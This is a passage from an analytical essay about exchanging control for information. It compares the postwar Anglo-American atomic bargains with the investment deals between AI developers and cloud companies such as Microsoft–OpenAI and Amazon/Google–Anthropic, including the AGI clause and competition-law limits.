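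That September, the negotiators agreed that there would be enough ore for all three countries' programmes, which reduced Britain's bargaining power. But Britain also needed American help less. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1949) record the British delegates' belief that Britain could make and test a bomb with what it already had.

The Soviet Union had recently tested its first atomic bomb, and in December 1949 the Americans suggested a much broader exchange. Arneson sent the British a summary, *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee (Arneson)* (1949). The countries would share information on all aspects of atomic weapons, and leading British and Canadian scientists would join the American programme. Britain would cut back its own weapons effort for several years but could still make some components. Arneson stressed that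 these were not formal proposals.

*Partnership In Atomic Weapons* (1949), in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, went further and reported a tentative agreement under which only the United States would make bombs and Britain would share its research secrets. It also reported that Britain had never used its right to half of the Congo ore, although the two countries had split new ore equally in 1946. The American summary is the more reliable source on what was offered.

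This trade would have left Britain more exposed than the 1948 bargain did. Once its leading scientists had moved and its own programme had shrunk, Britain would have had little to fall back on if the Americans stopped sharing information.

The talks broke down over the case of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team and spied for the Soviet Union. In February 1950, another New Zealand newspaper, the Press, reported in *OFFICIAL U.S. DISCUSSIONS* (1950) that some members of Congress expected the case to increase opposition to sharing with Britain. Further spy scandals followed, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

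### A promise that left no official trace

During the Korean War, Truman's answers at a press conference on 30 November 1950 gave the impression that he was considering using the bomb in China. Attlee met him in Washington the next week. The Americans expected Attlee to ask that Britain at least be consulted before any use of the bomb, and their position paper recommended against any commitment that would restrict the United States.

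Truman nevertheless told Attlee on 7 December that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down made it no better. Philip Jessup, an American ambassador who was present, recorded the exchange in a single copy for the secretary of state's office, but the Americans left it out of their official account.

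The next day, the two leaders approved two sentences about the bomb for their public statement. American officials then treated those sentences as the whole of their position, "no more and no less", and argued that the sentences had replaced Truman's promise. They asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British kept the promise in their own files but removed it from the copy they gave the Americans.

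So within three years, Britain had gone from a written right of consent to an oral promise of consultation that the United States would not acknowledge. Even if Truman had kept the promise, he could have ignored Attlee's advice.

### Why the exchange disappointed Britain

American law was a major obstacle, but the talks had stalled before Congress passed the McMahon Act. American officials also disagreed about how much the act prohibited. Vannevar Bush, who had helped to direct the wartime research, thought the information Britain wanted might count as basic science, which the act allowed. The commission's lawyer warned against relying on that provision. Britain bore the risk that the law would block the exchange, because the *Modus Vivendi* ended the veto at once but promised information only as far as the law permitted. Britain could have insisted on keeping the veto until Congress had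 authorised the exchange.

Cooperation suffered in 1945 and 1946 mostly because the terms were vague. The Quebec Agreement had distinguished research from plant design, but the 1945 memorandum promised cooperation without specifying which it covered, so Truman and Attlee could both claim to be following it. The list of nine areas was an improvement, but it set no dates or amounts, so the Americans could share very little in an area without clearly breaking the agreement.

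Another problem with the bargain was that Britain gave up its veto in a day but was to receive the information over years. After January 1948, Britain could no longer offer to give up the veto in return for the next piece of information.

Suppose the sender loses 1 by providing each yearly batch of information and gains 3 from each year free of the veto. If the receiver gives up the veto permanently at the start, the sender is better off by 1 a year if it sends nothing. If the receiver suspends the veto for one year at a time, and renews the suspension only after receiving that year's batch, a sender that withholds a batch avoids a loss of 1 but forgoes a gain of 3. The veto should end permanently only when the last batch arrives. The same incentive keeps Alice honest while Bob can still withhold his daily readings.

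The ore allocations show how such a term can help. They ran out after two years, so the Americans had to negotiate again in 1949, and they then discussed sharing weapons information that the 1948 bargain had not covered. The Soviet test probably also contributed to this better offer.

Much of this happened because the Americans needed Britain less. They had wanted British knowledge in 1941 and British ore in 1947, but by late 1949 they expected to have enough ore. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The exchange recovered in 1958, when the United States amended its law to share nuclear information with Britain. Wartime promises had not secured this sharing, and it seems to have come about because of British capability and American anxiety about the Soviet Union.

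### Reasons for caution

Several causes overlapped in this case, and we can't know how it would have gone without the spy scandals, the Soviet test or the change of president. Britain might not have received more information even if it had kept the veto, because Congress could have passed an even stricter law or cut aid that Britain badly needed.

It is also uncertain how much of the bargain was a trade of control for information. The *Modus Vivendi* covered both, but it did not specify what Britain would get for giving up the veto, and Britain may have done so mainly to protect Marshall aid and good relations. The sources are mostly American papers, written by officials who had to satisfy Congress, and they don't show how much the British cabinet valued the veto.

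The veto may have been worth little by then, in which case the British did well to get anything for it. It came from a secret agreement between two wartime leaders, and under American law only the president could authorise the use of the bomb. Britain had no physical means of stopping him. Co-owners of an AI system could make a veto much harder to ignore, for example by requiring both owners' keys before the system takes certain actions. An owner who gave up a key would then be conceding more than Britain did, and would have more reason to keep it until the information arrived.

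## Information and control between AI companies and their investors

The nearest thing to a co-owned AI system today is probably a model that one company develops with another's money and computers. Microsoft finances OpenAI this way, and Amazon and Google finance Anthropic. The investors get a lot of information from the developers and some influence over them, in exchange for money and computing power. These deals differ from the trade Critch wanted, in which the owner who supplies the information gains control.

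The investors are also not co-owners of the AI system. They hold shares in the developer, which give them no recognised say in how its models weigh their interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned public sale of shares, shows how little control can come with a large investment. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold a class of stock without votes. After the sale, a company owned by the founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally elect most of the board. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has also accepted a 12 per cent cap on its stake.

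### What the cloud companies obtained

The best public evidence on these deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator. The FTC used its legal powers to require all five companies to hand over internal documents, which they did until September 2024. Its staff redacted or anonymised many of the terms but included some figures from public reports.

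| Subject | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Cloud spending the developer promised | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |
| What the investor received | A share of profits, up to $92 billion | Non-voting shares | Non-voting shares |

Much of the money therefore returns to the investor as payment for cloud services. One investor calculated that it could recover its spending even if its partner ran out of money, by using the computers itself or renting them to others.

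The investors' control mostly concerned advice and distribution. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one deal let the investor's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

One developer effectively could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. It also could not keep a much better version for its own customers. These restrictions work like a narrow veto over launches but give the investor no say in how the model behaves.

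The investors' access to information went much further. More than one deal gave the investor access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with the right to test or sell it. FTC staff also found that:

- At least one investor planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's.
- One investor could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends.
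- Another valued its partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what computing infrastructure AI would need in future.
- At least one deal placed employees of one company inside the other, and a participant called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

Some information also went to the developers. The investors' engineers helped them, and at least one developer sought training data from its investor's products.

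All three investors build their own AI models, so they could expropriate what the developers share with them. This kind of risk makes owners reluctant to share information. One company's internal document described the risk that investors would end up "cloning" their partners' research. FTC staff listed this as something to watch but did not report that anyone had misused what they learned.

### How Microsoft's rights changed

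Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI planned to license it some technologies that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly, AI that can do most of what people can. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). The 2019 contract, which later became public as evidence in a lawsuit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (techyes, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026).

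The companies revised the terms at least three times between the start of 2025 and April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The table compares the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 with those that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April 2026.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
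| Microsoft's right to confidential research methods | Until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until a panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, whatever OpenAI's technical progress, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI | Not mentioned | Ended |
| Where OpenAI can sell access for software developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud, with an exception for American national security customers | On any cloud |

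The October terms made an unusual distinction between a model and the knowledge of how to make one. Under them, research methods included models that OpenAI meant only for research or its own use, but not a model's architecture, its weights (the numbers that training produces) or the code for running and fine-tuning it. When the research rights ended, Microsoft could therefore keep using the models it had licensed, but would not necessarily learn how to build the next one.

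Microsoft has long had some protection against a break with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft's position resembles that of a co-owner who can leave with a copy of the system, although the copy would go out of date without the methods used to develop it.

### What became of the research rights

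The April statements do not settle whether Microsoft still has a right to OpenAI's research methods. Both companies described a licence to "models and products" and did not mention the methods. They said that revenue-share payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but did not say this about any other term.

Willison and The Verge, a technology news site, both conclude from that phrase that the AGI clause is dead. Foley (2026) reads it the same way in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are right about the payments, and the exclusive licence that was to last until AGI has also ended. But the research rights also depended on AGI, and the announcements did not remove that condition.

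An amendment normally leaves in place whatever it doesn't change, so Microsoft most likely keeps its research rights until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030. The companies could also have ended those rights, or kept only the date, without announcing it. The companies did not say that AGI no longer matters to the contract, and the April amendment does not prove it.

### Whether OpenAI shared what Microsoft expected

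A right to information is of little use if the other side can leave things out. In *Microsoft's star AI chief peers into OpenAI's code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (June 2024), Albergotti reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI work, had been examining OpenAI's secret algorithms. Microsoft's intellectual property rights allowed this. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

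That autumn, Suleyman was less successful. Holmes, a reporter at The Information, described a video call in which Suleyman asked OpenAI's staff to explain how its new model, o1, worked. He was annoyed that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation on how it had trained o1 to reason through a question before answering. Holmes's sources were someone on the call and two other Microsoft employees who had heard about it from colleagues.

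This is reasonable evidence that the two companies disagreed about documentation. It doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the contract, because the sources were on Microsoft's side and the agreement in force at the time was confidential. OpenAI may have thought it didn't owe Microsoft those documents, or didn't owe them yet.

The dispute still shows that buyers of methods have trouble asking for a technique they have never heard of. Microsoft could complain about o1 because it knew that the model reasoned before answering and that the explanation was missing. A deal for readings from Bob's meters is easier to enforce, because Alice can see when a day's reading is missing. A co-owner who wants to learn methods should probably ask to place engineers in the other's team, as at least one of the companies in the FTC study did, rather than rely on a promise of documents.

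### What each side gave in return

The investors received shares, profit rights and cloud exclusivity mainly in exchange for money and computing power. FTC staff found that more than one company seemed to see the investments and the cloud commitments as linked, although one had publicly described them as separate. The same packages included access to technology, which helped make the investment attractive, but no disclosed term priced that access separately.

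The October 2025 agreement comes closest to a trade of control for information. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's computing business before other suppliers. It also let OpenAI develop some products with other companies and publish the weights of some models. In return, Microsoft may have obtained longer rights to OpenAI's models, including those built after AGI. It would then, like Alice, have given up some control to learn more from its partner.

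But the same agreement included a promise by OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and it supported a restructuring of OpenAI that left Microsoft with a stake of about 27 per cent, worth some $135 billion. The announcement didn't match each concession to a benefit. Given the sums involved, the cloud contract seems at least as likely as the longer licence to have persuaded Microsoft to give up its right of first refusal.

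In April 2026, Microsoft gave up exclusivity and stopped having to share revenue with OpenAI, and the payments it receives no longer depend on AGI. This looks more like trading control for money than for information. The exclusivity was already weakening, as Foley describes. OpenAI had agreed to use Google's cloud the previous summer, and in February 2026 Amazon won the exclusive right among outside cloud companies to distribute a new OpenAI platform, alongside a planned investment of $50 billion. In a joint statement with Microsoft that month, OpenAI confirmed that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not sue.

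Nothing in the FTC study, the companies' announcements or the reporting on their contracts shows one party getting control directly in exchange for information. Such a term could still exist, because Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements and FTC staff withheld many details. One Anthropic rule does connect control and information. Rijo reports that employees will lose a new class of voting stock if they go to work for a competitor. The rule takes votes away from people whose knowledge could now help a rival, rather than rewarding anyone for sharing what they know.

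These developers didn't ask for control because they already ran their own models and needed money and computers to train larger ones. Bob would also ask Alice for money and computers if she had them and he didn't have enough. Owners are more likely to trade control for information when they can both cover their share of the costs and have already agreed to share the decisions.

### Why AGI was a poor trigger

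The original contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied a large change of rights to the arrival of AGI, which OpenAI could declare but nobody could measure. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, because this would free its technology from Microsoft's claims, and Microsoft had a reason to deny that AGI had arrived. Experts could also disagree about the same evidence, since they would have to decide which work counted as economically valuable and how reliably a system had to do it.

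Such a clause can discourage investment even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose access to Bob's methods is worth 10 a year to Alice and costs Bob 4 a year, and Alice must spend 9 upfront to use them. Over a fixed two-year term, they gain 20 − 8 − 9 = 3 between them, so some price would leave both better off.

Now suppose Bob can end her access whenever he declares that the system has reached a milestone. Once Alice has spent the 9, he can demand money not to declare it. If they split the yearly gain of 6 equally, she pays him 7 a year and keeps 3. That leaves her only 6 after two years, less than the 9 she would spend, so she won't invest unless Bob covers at least 3 of the cost in advance.

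Microsoft invested billions despite the clause, perhaps because AGI seemed distant in 2019. A clause like this does more harm as the event gets closer and a declaration becomes more believable.

The companies tried three fixes. Under a 2023 agreement that Willison describes, OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but this test still required a forecast of what the systems could earn.

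The target may also have been rising. California Insider reports from the trial over OpenAI's future that Microsoft's own target return was $92 billion and would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI met it. After four increases it would be about $191 billion before inflation. If the profit test followed the investors' entitlements, the contract's definition of AGI would have become harder to meet each year, regardless of what the technology could do.

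The October 2025 agreement required an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This protected Microsoft against a false declaration, but the process still began only when OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI mostly had reasons to declare early, since verification would end its revenue-share payments and Microsoft's research rights. One reason to wait was that, before AGI was declared, the contract limited how much computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology, and a declaration would apparently have lifted that limit.

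The same agreement also set a final date for the research rights, which was probably the best of the three repairs. Because those rights would end after 2030 in any case, a dispute over AGI could affect little more than five years of access. The April amendment also used a date and a cap for the revenue share, and Microsoft said the amendment offered "greater predictability". Anthropic's investors have also chosen events that both sides can measure. Rijo describes funding that depends on Anthropic's revenue and on how much computing capacity arrives.

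Co-owners could combine these methods. Suppose Bob's access to the system's logs must end when Alice's engineers can run the system alone. The contract could define this as 30 days of operation without his help, and set a final date in case the engineers never manage it. It could also end his access in ten equal steps, so that a dispute over any one step would put only a tenth of the value at risk.

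### What competition law allows rivals to share

So far, the trades between Alice and Bob have needed only their own consent. Competition law also protects their customers, who can suffer from an exchange that benefits both companies. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an exchange of information can violate it even without an agreement on prices. In 1969, the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had told each other the latest prices they charged particular customers. The companies dominated their regional market, and the court found that the exchange tended to keep prices stable.

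American courts judge most information exchanges by their likely effects. Current prices, customer lists and product plans are riskier to share than old or combined figures, especially when a few companies dominate a market. Sharing technical information can also be a problem if it helps rivals coordinate what they release. In the deals the FTC studied, some commercially sensitive data, including customer numbers and revenue trends, reached companies that sell competing models. But those companies were also suppliers and investors, which have legitimate uses for some of that data. FTC staff did not judge whether any of the deals broke the law.

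Control can also attract regulatory scrutiny. American law limits when one person can be a director of two competing companies, and in the European Union a deal that gives one company decisive influence over another can require merger approval. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI while regulators were examining the partnership, but an OpenAI spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information. The scrutiny therefore reduced Microsoft's formal influence but did not end the flow of information, which was the more direct risk to competition.

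Direct rivals also struggle to arrange exchanges that would serve the public. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed in 2026 to test each other's models. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the deal collapsed after they had begun drafting contracts. Each company would have been letting a competitor look for weaknesses in its main product, which could explain the collapse even if competition law was not an obstacle.

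The outside host and delayed announcement that protect Bob from expropriation should also reduce the electricity companies' legal risk. The companies should keep their prices, customer lists and bidding plans out of the system, and have a lawyer approve the categories of data before the meters start running. If Alice wants to give Bob a veto over her own business instead of weight in the shared system, they may need a regulator's approval first.
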